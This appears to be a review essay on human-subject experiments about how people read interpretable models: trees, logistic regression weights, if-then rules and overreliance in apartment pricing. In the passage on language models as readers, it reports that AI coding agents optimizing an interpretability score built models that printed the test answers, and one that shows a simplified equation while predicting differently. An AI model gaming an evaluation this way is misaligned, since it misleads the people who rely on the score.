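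Piltaver and colleagues tested only decision trees and varied their structure. They asked 69 people, some novices and some experts in data mining, 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. Difficulty depended most on how far down the tree a reader had to go to answer the question. An eleven-leaf tree is easier to use for a patient whose leaf is two splits down than a six-leaf tree is for a patient whose leaf is five splits down. Measuring simplicity by counting leaves would rank these two trees in the wrong order. This fits the idea that size matters less when people can read a model in parts, at least for questions about a single case.

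### Counting the steps

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested whether the number of steps in a calculation predicts how well people do it. They recruited 1,000 people with at least a high-school education and analyzed the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had really tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. The features were meaningless and had names like "a" and "b", so knowledge of the subject couldn't help.

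Participants saw the tree as a chart. For the other models, they got a worksheet with blanks for each multiplication and addition. After answering yes or no for one case, they saw the same case with one feature changed and answered again, this time without blanks for a new calculation. A guess would be right half the time on each question.

| Model | Original case correct | Changed case correct | Both correct |
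|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Slack and colleagues conclude that trees and logistic regression are interpretable and that neural networks are not, because people beat chance on the changed case with the first two but not with the neural network. But a group can beat chance even when many of its members can't work out the model's answer. If everyone who couldn't work out the tree's answer guessed, a score of 77% means that only about 54% worked it out, and the same calculation gives 27% for logistic regression. These figures are rough, since a person who makes an arithmetic mistake may still get the right label, but both are far lower than they would be for a model that anyone could read. On the original case, logistic regression had no statistically significant advantage over the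 neural network. Participants followed almost the same worksheet for both, which suggests that the layout of the calculation mattered as much as the kind of model.

Slack and colleagues counted the elementary operations a computer performs for a given case. For one of their trees, a route with five questions took 17 operations and a route with ten took 32. People took longer as the count rose for all three models, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. Trees were the only model for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. Slack and colleagues suggest that the other models covered too narrow a range of counts, or that some participants never understood the worksheets. The count is therefore a good guide to effort, but it is uncertain from these data whether it also predicts errors.

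### Length, new concepts and repetition

Lage and colleagues studied what makes a set of rules slow to use. The rules described the food preferences or medical needs of invented aliens, so that participants could not draw on experience. The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could control them exactly. Participants had to pick a meal or medicine that fitted the rules, check whether somebody else's choice fitted them, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would change the result of that check. The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of times a condition recurred, and the number of new concepts.

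A new concept here is a combination of conditions that the reader has to treat as a unit. For example, a set of rules might define "flu-like" as "coughing or feverish" and then use the word in two places. Each additional concept slowed readers by about 6 seconds, and each additional line by only about 1. Going from one concept to five added roughly 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9. In the paper's regression results, the effect of length is statistically clear only for medicines, although Lage and colleagues write that it was clear for the food experiment. An extra repetition of a condition added 2 seconds at most, which may have been chance. Researchers had worked to reduce such repetition, but Lage and colleagues suggest that reducing length and new concepts deserves more effort.

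People also took longer to answer when the rules defined a concept once and then used its name than when the rules spelled out the conditions each time. The difference was 13 seconds for medicines and 8 seconds for food. This gives some reason to doubt the common advice to break complicated reasoning into named pieces. People may have been slower because they had learned the names only half a minute earlier and did not yet remember each concept as a single unit. Lage and colleagues leave open whether concepts that readers already know would work better.

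None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think people took longer over harder rules. They would expect more mistakes under a time limit, and nurses and loan officers often work under one. The sample was also selective, because only 367 of the 900 people recruited remained in the analysis. Most of the others had failed the practice questions. Many of them were probably rushing to get paid, but nobody can tell how many had tried and could not follow the rules.

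In most of the experiments, even these selected readers were slower and less accurate at saying whether a change would matter than at picking a suitable meal or medicine. To say whether a change would matter, they had to apply the rules twice and compare the results. A person may therefore be able to apply a model's rules and still struggle to work out what would have to be different for a refused applicant to be accepted, which is what the applicant most wants to know.

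### Interpretable models against a black box

In practice, the choice is often between a transparent model and a black box that nobody could calculate by hand. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of model in one study on predicting whether Portuguese high-school students would fail, and another on predicting whether houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. Each study had 168 participants, from schools for the student study and from the real-estate industry for the housing study. They knew more about the subject than the general public but were not experts in machine learning.

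The interpretable models were a decision tree and a linear regression. The black box was a random forest, which combines many trees, and participants saw it with or without a SHAP chart for the case. Everyone read an overview that included each feature's overall importance to the model. People with an interpretable model then saw the tree diagram, or the formula and its cut-off, while people with the plain black box saw nothing more.

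Each participant used one interpretable model and one black box, in random order. For each model, they predicted the output for one student or house and named the feature most important to the model overall. They also used five-point scales to rate how well they understood the system and how confusing they found it.

On the two objective tasks, Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes in either setting. The p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large, was 0.30 for prediction in both settings and about 0.1 for naming the feature. Each person gave only one answer per task for each model, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, the result counts against the assumption that an interpretable model has an obvious advantage for the people who use it.

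Participants rated interpretable models as significantly more confusing in both settings, and in housing they also reported understanding them significantly less well. This contradicts the paper's own summary, which lists the ratings among four measures that showed no difference. Bell and colleagues think that extra information overloaded people, and that the plain black box benefited from showing so little.

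Grouping the tree with the linear formula also obscures how much their results differed. In the school study, 41 of the 77 participants who saw the formula counted as confused, compared with 22 of the 83 who saw the tree and 14 of the 69 who saw only the black box's overview. In the housing study, people with the tree predicted its output significantly better than people with the formula or the plain black box predicted theirs. People with the SHAP chart did best, but not significantly better than those with the tree. So one transparent display, the tree, did help with prediction in the housing study. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who also used house prices, likewise found black boxes harder to simulate.

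Bell and colleagues add that a black box can be both the most accurate model and the best understood. The models hardly differed in overall accuracy, but tax assessors might have time to inspect only the quarter of houses that a model ranks highest. Among those houses, the best black box, a model of boosted trees, was correct for 85%, and the best interpretable model for 78%. However, the survey used a different black box, a random forest, which scored 78%, the same as the decision tree.

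### The feature at the root

In both settings, people who saw the tree did worst at naming the most important feature. Bell and colleagues report that participants often chose the feature at the root or one at the bottom of the tree, although the overview gave each feature's importance. Sokol and Vogt cite this error against the idea that trees are self-explanatory.

People who saw the decision tree disagreed more about which feature mattered most in the housing study than in the school study. Of the 76 people with the housing tree, 30 chose the size of the living area, 24 the size above ground and 20 the grade of the house, so at most 39% can have been right. Of the 84 people with the linear formula for housing, 71 chose the grade of the house. In the school study, 65 of the 83 people with the tree chose the first-year grade, which was also the usual answer for every other model. Bell and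 colleagues acknowledge that some participants misread the question and tried to say what mattered for the particular student or house they saw, rather than for the model overall.

The root of a decision tree can mislead people about a single case. In a small invented example, the tree first splits students by whether they have more than 10 absences. If they do, it predicts failure for a grade below 12. If not, it predicts failure only for a grade below 8. For a student with a grade of 5, the tree therefore predicts failure regardless of absences.

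| | Grade below 8 | Grade 8 to 11 | Grade 12 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 absences | fail | fail | pass |
| 10 absences or fewer | fail | pass | pass |

Ana has 15 absences and a grade of 6, and the tree predicts that she will fail. Absences are the root feature, but they make no difference to her result. With perfect attendance she would go down the other branch, where a grade of 6 also leads to "fail". A teacher might still think that attendance explains the prediction, because it comes first on her route. For a student with the same absences and a grade of 10, attendance does determine the prediction.

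The root can also mislead people about the whole model, because other features can appear in many of the questions below it. If a fifth of students have grades between 8 and 11, attendance can change the prediction only for that fifth, whereas a different grade could change it for anyone. Choosing the root is still an understandable guess, because the usual training programs start the tree with the question that best separates the cases on its own. Ana's situation is easier to see in the table, because the two entries in the first column are the same. This may be one reason the business students did better with tables.

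### Predicting without understanding

Bell and colleagues compare a black box to a television, which people can operate without knowing how it produces a picture. Páez would object that this functional understanding is too limited to count as understanding.

Participants could do well by predicting the student's result and ignoring the model, so their correct answers may not show that they understood it. A teacher who knows that first-year grades matter most can guess that a model will predict failure for a student with very low ones. "Pass" is also a good default, because a baseline program that learned nothing from the students' details was right 77% of the time. Knowledge of the world helps least when the model does something unexpected, such as predicting a lower risk of death for asthma patients, which is when a professional most needs to understand it.

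Slack and colleagues prevented this by using meaningless features, but participants could still succeed by following instructions. The last step of the worksheet for logistic regression was to put the total $t$ into

$$\frac{1}{1+2.7^{-t}}$$

and answer "yes" if the result was above 0.5. That happens exactly when $t$ is positive. Somebody who understood the formula would look at the sign of the total and stop, while somebody who didn't could type the whole expression into a search engine, as the worksheet suggested, and get the same mark.

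Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because a person may know which way every feature pushes the prediction and still add up the terms incorrectly. In Bell's housing study, people with the linear formula were significantly better than those with the tree at naming the most important feature, but significantly worse at predicting the output. A study with only one of these tasks would have missed this reversal. Simulation is a reasonable minimum test for a model that people have to run by hand, but testing whether they understand how it works also requires questions they can't answer with common sense or a worksheet.

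### Seeing the workings and changing the inputs

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, included such questions in a study of university admissions. Their model was linear, with fifteen features and four possible decisions from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The researchers hid the names of some features so that participants could not rely on prior expectations, such as that better grades help an applicant. One question asked what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70.

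The study varied whether the display included a bar chart of how the weighted features added up to the decision, or showed only the applicant's details and the decision. It also varied whether people could change an applicant's details and watch the result, or could only browse a fixed set of applicants. A control group got only a list of the features. The 199 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, answered 12 questions and rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. The averages below were calculated from the published regression coefficients.

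| Display | Correct out of 12 | Self-rated understanding | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of features only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Fixed applicants, no workings | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed applicants, with workings | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable applicants, no workings | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable applicants, with workings | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues report that seeing the workings raised scores by about one question and left self-rated understanding unchanged. They suggest that the chart made people aware of complexity they would otherwise have missed, or took effort to read and so lowered their confidence. The true gain in scores is probably smaller, because the coefficients are consistent with each other only if the comparison group includes the control participants, who had no applicants to look at. When the displays differ only in the workings, the gain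 is 0.8 of a question with fixed applicants and 0.6 with adjustable ones, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Cheng and colleagues also write that all four displays beat the control, but the display with fixed applicants and no workings did not do so significantly.

Being able to change the inputs helped more. It raised quiz scores by more than one and a half questions and also raised self-rated understanding, but it took people at least four extra minutes. Some of the benefit may come from the extra time spent on the model. The paper's description of the timing also suggests that participants could still use the display during the quiz, in which case they could have looked up some answers by entering the details.

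This comparison comes close to testing whether transparency is necessary. People who saw the workings but could not change anything got 6.0 questions right, and people who changed inputs without seeing the workings got 6.9. For questions about outputs and the direction of effects, experimenting with a black box was at least as useful as looking inside a transparent model. But linear models are the easiest to learn this way, because each feature always moves the output in the same direction. With thresholds and interactions, people would have many more chances to generalize wrongly, as Páez warns.

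Participants with a bachelor's degree answered about one more quiz question correctly than those without one, but did not rate their understanding higher. Being more comfortable with technology was associated with higher self-rated understanding but not with better quiz scores. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that education or technical experience changed which display worked best, so the study gives little support to the idea that seeing a model's workings mainly helps trained readers. The best-performing group still got more than a third of the answers wrong.

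### Language models as readers

Experiments with people are slow, and some researchers have started to give similar questions to language models. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this to design statistical models for AI agents that analyze data. Its program prints a fitted model as text, gives the text to a language model, and asks questions such as what the fitted model would predict for a given case or which feature is most important. The fitted model's interpretability score is the share of questions that the language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-4o, answers correctly. On 157 held-out questions, ordinary linear regression scored 0.69, a small decision tree 0.66, and TabPFN, a pretrained neural network, 0.17.

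No people took part, so these scores are not evidence about human understanding, and Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well they measure it. A language model reads a printout, whereas people usually look at a diagram or chart, so different things may be difficult for each. Linear regression scored slightly above the small tree with GPT-4o, but Slack's participants did far better with trees than with logistic regression. Because the questions differed, this shows only that the rankings cannot be assumed to match. Scores from two other language models correlated strongly with GPT-4o's, at 0.83 and 0.85, so language models tend to agree with each other.

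Optimizing for such a score can also go wrong. Singh and colleagues had AI coding agents write hundreds of new models to raise both accuracy and the score, and some of these models printed the answers to the test questions. HingeEBM, one of the most successful, prints a simplified linear equation but makes its predictions with a more precise calculation. It scored 0.71, even though people who read the equation see only an approximation of the model, which is Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations.

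Before using language models as a proxy for people, researchers would have to test both on the same displays and questions and check whether they make the same mistakes. They could start with Bell's housing tree and see whether the language model picks the root.

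## Experiments on what people wrongly infer from a transparent model

Suppose a bank truthfully tells a loan applicant that it refused her because of her income of €42,000. She now knows that her income counted against her, and she may also conclude that it was the strongest factor, although the bank told her nothing about the others. In *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (2023), Small, Xuan and colleagues plan to test people with a similar example. They argue that understanding an explanation means knowing both what information it offers and what it lacks. Forward simulation tests only whether people can use the information an explanation offers.

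The same group then tested both in an online experiment. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) call the facts an explanation conveys "explicated information" and what it leaves open "unspecified information". Kacper Sokol worked on the experiment, so it is not an independent check of the argument he made with Vogt.

### Four displays and eight statements

Xuan and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, 79% of whom reported negligible or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants read about an at-home health service that labels users as at high or low risk of a chronic disease. The researchers trained the models on real diabetes records with seven features, including glucose, age and body mass index (BMI). About half the participants worked with a logistic regression that used all seven features, and the rest with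 a decision tree that used only three.

Each person saw four displays in random order. One was the model itself, shown as a tree diagram or as an equation with a table of weights. A bar chart of feature importance showed how much the model relied on each feature overall. A decision surface, a two-dimensional chart, showed how one patient's label would change as two features varied and the rest stayed the same. The remaining display was a one-sentence counterfactual, stating, for example, that the patient would have been low risk with a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 29. Each display used a new disease and a new patient so that people could not carry over what they had learned.

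For each display, participants judged two statements as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". They could use the display to tell whether one of the statements was true. With the decision surface, for example, they could look up whether raising the patient's glucose to 135 would change the label. The display didn't contain enough information to judge the other statement, so the right answer was "cannot infer".

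All four displays came straight from the model, so the researchers could rule out an inaccurate display as the cause of a false conclusion. A post-hoc explanation of a black box may misdescribe it, and a person who reads the explanation correctly may then draw a false conclusion.

In the table below, the open statements come from the decision-tree group, and the scores cover both groups. Xuan and colleagues report the 39% for counterfactuals. The other three figures in the last column are estimates from their published regression coefficients.

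| Display | Statement that it leaves open | Correct on stated information | Correct on unspecified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Blood pressure matters most for this patient's result | 50% | about 27% |
| Counterfactual | BMI and glucose matter most for this patient's result | 53% | 39% |
| Feature importance | Raising BMI and age will raise the predicted risk | 68% | about 20% |
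| Decision surface | BMI and glucose matter most for this patient's result | 85% | about 24% |

Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time. On statements about unspecified information, people did little better than that with the counterfactual and worse with the other displays. On average, they chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was right for four. By the same estimates, they chose it for about 28% of the statements that the display left open and about 19% of those that it settled, so they barely distinguished between the two.

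Participants shown the model itself also scored poorly. Their 50% was no better than ruling out "cannot infer" and guessing between "true" and "false", even though this was the only display that contained the complete model.

### How far to trust the comparison between displays

Xuan and colleagues conclude, as their title claims, that the displays people find easiest to understand also mislead them most. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people overlook what is missing. It comes from four displays, with one statement of each type per display, and the statements differed in difficulty. To answer the question about the counterfactual, people had to notice that the counterfactual described the smallest change that would alter the label, and deduce that any smaller change would fail. With the decision surface, they only had to find a point on a chart.

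Only the counterfactual showed a statistically significant difference on unspecified information. The model itself was the hardest display to understand, yet people were not significantly better at recognizing its limits than those of the two easy charts. The fairest comparison is between the counterfactual and the decision surface, because the open statement in the table was the same for both. People were more likely to resist that statement when they saw the counterfactual, possibly because a single sentence looks incomplete, while a full-color chart of two features looks like a picture of the whole model.

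Some of the answers marked wrong are more defensible than the marking suggests. The bars for feature importance have no direction, so they can't show whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the predicted risk. But most people know that a high BMI goes with diabetes, and a participant who answered "true" may have relied on that knowledge without misreading the chart. The answer may even be correct about the model. Such answers still show that people mix what they know about the disease with what they know about the model, which is dangerous when the two disagree, as with the pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk for asthma patients.

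The statement about blood pressure raises a different problem. A reader with the full tree could measure what mattered for one patient in several reasonable ways, and the study did not specify which one counted. Participants again tended to name the feature at the root.

### Confidence in the wrong conclusion

Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They averaged 72 on stated information and 67 on unspecified information, so they had some sense that statements about unspecified information were harder. People who answered correctly were more confident on stated information, but on unspecified information, those who correctly answered "cannot infer" were less confident than those who answered "true" or "false". That difference was statistically clear for feature importance and for the model itself, but not for the other two displays.

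Some participants may have chosen "cannot infer" because they felt lost, but this doesn't seem to explain much of the result, since the least confident participants chose it only slightly more often than average. Participants who got more of the stated information right did not do significantly better on the unspecified information.

Asking users whether they feel sure is therefore a poor way for a hospital or bank to find those who have misunderstood. Clarity ratings have the same weakness. Participants found the decision surface the easiest display and rated it more than two points higher than the model itself on a seven-point scale, but only about a quarter recognized what it left undetermined.

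### Why the weights of a logistic regression mislead

In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people made mistakes by inferring things the display did not show. Logistic regression can mislead even a reader who takes the printed weights at face value.

The model adds up its weighted features and puts the total through its S-shaped function. This total is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 90% means odds of 9. Raising a feature with a weight of 0.7 by one unit adds 0.7 to the total, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.7}$, or about 2.

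Doubling the odds doesn't double the risk, and its effect on the risk depends on where the person started:

| Risk before | Odds before | Odds after | Risk after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.22 | 18% | 8 points |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 67% | 17 points |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 95% | 5 points |

A reader might take a weight of 0.7 to mean 70 percentage points, which is wrong for everybody. A more careful reader may learn that the weight doubles the odds but remember this as "doubles the risk". That is nearly right for rare outcomes, because a risk of 1% becomes 2%, but it is wrong at 50%, where doubling the risk would make it 100%.

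Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, give an example in which the same weight leads to different decisions for two people. A feature has a weight of 1.61, so each additional unit multiplies the odds by 5, and a risk of 50% or more counts as high. One more unit raises Alice's risk from 10% to 36% and Bob's from 25% to 62.5%. Both have received the same true explanation, but only Bob becomes high risk, and neither could have seen this from the weight.

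The problem also affects GAMs that predict probabilities, since their curves add up to log-odds in the same way. A doctor can see from such a curve where the risk rises, but not by how many percentage points for a given patient.

### Professionals and a straight-line remedy

Dervovic and colleagues tested this on AI researchers and practitioners at their firm, JP Morgan. They invited 101 people and analyzed the answers of 36. Participants saw the weights of two small models with two features each, along with the inputs and outputs for one case. The researchers then changed one input and asked participants to predict whether each output would rise or fall and by roughly how much. The options for the size of the change were 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and "don't know".

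The two models were a logistic regression and a straight-line version of it. People were good at predicting the direction of the change with both, which only requires looking at the sign of the weight. On questions about the size of the change, the share of correct answers was 23 to 50 percentage points higher with the straight-line model. With the logistic regression, the most common response to those questions was "don't know", and only a few answers were correct.

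This is weaker evidence against logistic regression than it appears, because the researchers deliberately didn't tell participants which kind of model they were seeing. A specialist who knew the model was logistic could have calculated the probabilities. Participants instead had to infer from three training examples how the weights produced outputs, and a straight line is much easier to guess than an S-curve. The study shows that professionals can't work out probabilities from the weights alone. Anyone given published weights without the formula would be in the same position.

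The straight-line version, called a linearised additive model, is also the remedy that Dervovic and colleagues propose. It requires no new training. The developer takes the logistic model's total $s$ and replaces the S-curve with the three-piece line that fits it best:

$$\text{risk} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{5.2}, \text{ cut off at 0 and 1}$$

Dividing a weight by 5.2 then gives the change in probability. A weight of 0.7 adds 13.5 percentage points for everybody, unless the result reaches 0% or 100%.

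On public credit and bankruptcy data, this change reduced accuracy very little. The AUC didn't measurably fall for plain logistic regression, and it fell by about 0.003 for two more flexible additive models. Little or no drop is expected because AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, and the line keeps them in the same order except where the cut-offs create ties. The predicted probabilities lost slightly more accuracy. The average gap between predicted and actual rates grew by around 0.005, and the largest gap by around 0.03.

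The cut-offs are a serious drawback in medicine. The line turns any risk below about 7% into 0% and any risk above about 93% into 100%. On Lending Club loan data, about 80% of the predictions from the linearised flexible models were exactly 0 or 1. Many of the risks doctors discuss with patients are below 7%, so a screening program could not distinguish a patient at 0.5% from one at 5%. Dervovic and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unsuitable where such differences matter, and suggest a gentler slope, which would fit the original model less well.

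A points score offers a simpler solution because it has few enough totals to print the risk beside each one. In Rudin's recidivism score, going from 1 point to 2 raises the risk from 50% to 73%, while going from 3 to 4 raises it from 88% to 95%. Readers can look up the risks without knowing about odds, and the model loses no accuracy. A useful experiment would compare such a table with a linearised model, particularly among people with no training in statistics.

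Here too, participants' preferences were an unreliable guide to their performance. They did far better with the straight-line model, but most said neither model was easier to use. Thirteen preferred the straight-line model and one preferred the logistic regression.

### When a rule is convincing

If-then rules avoid the problem of odds, and researchers often assume that the shortest rule is the easiest to interpret. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility, which this assumption conflates. A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. Researchers can test comprehensibility by marking people's answers, but plausibility is a matter of opinion, so they have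 to ask people how plausible they find a model.

They illustrate the difference with elephants. The rule "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is short and easy to apply. A description that also mentions size, gray skin, tusks and big ears identifies the same animals, but it describes them more fully, and people may find it more satisfying.

To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed crowdworkers in the United States, Britain and Canada pairs of rules that a program had learned from data, and asked which was more plausible. The rules concerned poisonous mushrooms, traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, and film ratings. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that applied to the same or a similar number of cases. For example, one rule for edible mushrooms mentioned only a smell of anise, while the longer one listed the gills, stalk, ring and spore color.

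Across 1,002 judgments, people did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four subjects. They preferred longer ones for mushrooms and cities, with rank correlations between length and preference of 0.37 and 0.20, where 0 would mean no relationship. They showed no clear preference for traffic and films. The longer rules were about as good, so preferring them was not a mistake. But a developer who shortens a rule to make it easier to apply may also make it less convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short.

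### How misunderstanding can make a rule more convincing

Some of the appeal of long rules may come from misreading the word "and". In a rule, "smokers and people over 65" means people who are both. In everyday English, "and" often includes everybody in either group, as in "he invited friends and colleagues". Suppose a clinic has 40 patients who smoke and 30 who are over 65, with 10 in both groups. The rule covers 10 patients, but somebody who misreads "and" will think it covers 60. To that person, each added condition seems to widen the rule, although it narrows it.

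*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) surveys twenty biases that could affect how people read rules. In one experiment it describes, Hertwig and colleagues asked participants to shade diagrams to show what "and" meant, and about a quarter shaded both groups in full, not just their overlap. Kliegr and colleagues ran no experiment for the review, and most of their evidence comes from general psychology, so the review suggests which mistakes to look for but doesn't show how common they are with real models.

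Fürnkranz and colleagues did test this explanation. They repeated the comparison with new participants, who first had to pass a quiz in which some rules contained conditions that could not be true at the same time. Anyone who understood "and" should have rejected those rules. The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 13% to 44% for mushrooms and from 11% to 31% for cities. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (the correlation fell to −0.03) but persisted for mushrooms (0.28). Misreading "and" may therefore explain the preference in the cities task but not in the mushroom task. People could also fail the quiz through carelessness, so the failure rates are only an upper limit on how many misunderstood the word.

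The third experiment came closer to showing an error of judgment. Fürnkranz and colleagues gave participants rules for predicting film ratings and told them how often each rule was right and how many films it applied to. One rule predicted a bad rating for films in English and was right for 518 of 995. Another added the condition that the film came out in 2010 and was right for 29 of 55. The rates are 52% and 53%, but the second is far less certain. By the usual calculation, the true rate probably lies between 49% and 55% for the shorter rule and between 40% and 66% for the longer one.

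Participants favored rules with a higher success rate (correlation 0.24), but the number of films behind that rate had no detectable effect on their choices. A separate group had judged the same pairs without seeing these figures, and neither figure was related to that group's choices. The people who saw the figures understood and used the percentage, but treated a rate based on 55 films as if it were as reliable as one based on 995. This favors long rules, because each added condition leaves fewer cases, and a small group can have a high success rate by chance.

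Kliegr and colleagues recommend giving counts instead of percentages, as in "80 out of 100 films", because people reason better with counts in other tasks. This may not help, because participants in the film experiment saw both and still ignored the size of the group. Kliegr and colleagues also suggest giving a range, such as "between 40% and 66%", which might work better because it states the uncertainty explicitly.

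A rule can thus be convincing because somebody has misunderstood it. Kliegr and colleagues warn that finding a rule plausible doesn't mean understanding it, and that the opposite may often be true. A hospital that lets its doctors choose the most convincing of several equally accurate models would be measuring acceptance. Acceptance matters because doctors may ignore a model they find absurd, but the hospital would still need to check what they think the model does.

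### Would better instruction help?

Advocates of transparent models can reply that these errors come from poor instruction. A participant who spends three minutes with a bar chart has little chance to learn what it omits. If Sokol and Vogt are right that background knowledge is important, a short lesson should help.

The data on education partly support the reply. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people with more education did better on both kinds of statement. But the effect on unspecified information was small. Each step up a five-step education scale was associated with about 0.17 more correct answers out of four. On that trend, people with a graduate or professional degree would still get only about one in three right. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored higher on stated information, 2.74 out of 4 compared with 2.46, but there was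 no clear difference on unspecified information. Self-reported knowledge of machine learning also made no clear difference to scores on unspecified information, although very few participants claimed to know much about it.

Some of the other patterns are hard to explain. People who did better on a short test of reading graphs did slightly worse on stated information. Among those with a technical background, scores on stated information fell as education rose. With 200 people split into so many groups, these patterns may be due to chance, and the small benefits of education should also be treated with some caution.

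A degree also doesn't teach people how to read a particular display. Participants got a short note on what each display showed. For feature importance, they were told that a higher bar meant a more important factor, but not that the bars don't show the direction of a factor's effect. An obvious experiment would be to give half of the participants that extra sentence. Xuan and colleagues doubt that such warnings would be enough, because any one display leaves out a practically endless number of things. They would rather combine displays that fill each other's gaps, such as a decision surface and a feature importance chart, but they didn't test this either. Their results suggest a difficulty with this pairing, because people recognized the limits of the feature importance chart least often. A warning could also cover just the two or three conclusions that people are known to jump to, rather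 than every omission.

The quiz about "and" comes closest to testing instruction, because participants could see the correct answers afterwards. But it also removed everyone who failed, so it can't show whether the preference for longer rules about cities disappeared because people learned or because the confused participants were gone. Older studies in the review by Kliegr and colleagues suggest that teaching helps only partly. Training in logic reduced a related error, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, but the error remained common. In another study, paying people for correct answers cut the rate of this error from 58% to 33%. Even psychologists who knew statistics gave too little weight to sample size.

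The professionals at JP Morgan got the same training examples for both models and no explanation of either, but did much better when the weights were in units of probability. Where a developer can change the display or the form of the model so that the natural reading is the correct one, that seems safer than relying on every nurse and loan applicant to remember instructions.

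## Experiments on whether transparency improves decisions

Hospitals and lenders give their staff models to improve their decisions. People who can see how a transparent model works may accept its sound predictions more readily, and they may notice when a prediction is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested both ideas in four experiments with 3,800 people. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they could not adjust them to fit the results.

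### One set of predictions, four displays

Participants on Mechanical Turk estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear regression. The smaller version of the model used two features:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The larger version added six more features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers kept the three numbers above and fitted only the new weights. After rounding to the nearest $100,000, the two versions gave the same price for all but one apartment in the study.

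Some participants saw a "clear" model, with its weights on the screen, and others saw a black box that displayed only the predicted price. Each model used either two or eight features, which made four versions. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom got no model at all. Everyone practiced on ten apartments and learned the real price after each estimate. Twelve new apartments followed, this time without the real prices. For each one, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. If $m$ is the model's prediction, $u_m$ the person's guess at that prediction, and $u_a$ the person's own estimate of the price,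 then

$$\text{simulation error} = |m - u_m| \qquad \text{deviation} = |m - u_a|$$

Suppose the model predicts a price of $1.2 million for an apartment. A participant who guessed that it would predict $1 million has a simulation error of $200,000, a measure of how well she can work out the model's output. If she then estimates the price at $1.1 million, her deviation is $100,000, a measure of how closely she follows the model. A small deviation is good only if the model's prediction is sound, so the researchers analyzed ten ordinary apartments separately from two unusual ones.

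### Better simulation, but no better use

On the ordinary apartments, people with the transparent two-feature model had clearly the lowest simulation error. People who saw all eight weights had the highest, higher even than those with a black box. Eight multiplications may have been too much work for one apartment.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the eight-feature black box. They found no significant difference (p = 0.5), although participants reported slightly more confidence in the clear model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Participants with a model predicted more accurately than those without one, but on average they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

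The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of at least $50,000 in deviation, so they could have missed a smaller one. Their main comparison also changes both the visibility of the weights and the number of features. When the researchers separate the two in the appendix, people who saw weights in the first experiment followed the sound predictions slightly less closely than people who did not (p = 0.016).

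A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten in case New York's prices had confused people from elsewhere. The transparent two-feature model was again the easiest to simulate, but people still followed it no more closely than the eight-feature black box.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The researchers invented it to exploit a weakness they could see in the formula:

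| | With one bathroom | With three bathrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | $350,000 | $1,050,000 |
| 726 square feet | $726,000 | $726,000 |
| Fixed adjustment | −$260,000 | −$260,000 |
| Predicted price | $816,000 | $1,516,000 |

The two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the predicted price. In most apartments, a second or third bathroom comes with more bedrooms, so the weight for bathrooms probably includes part of the value of a bigger home. Hardly anyone would pay that much for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment. The two-feature model could not account for this because it did not use the number of bedrooms, as anyone who read its formula could see.

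Even so, transparency increased overreliance. People who saw the weights corrected the price less than people with a black box (p = 0.003), and this effect was stronger in the second experiment (p < 0.001).

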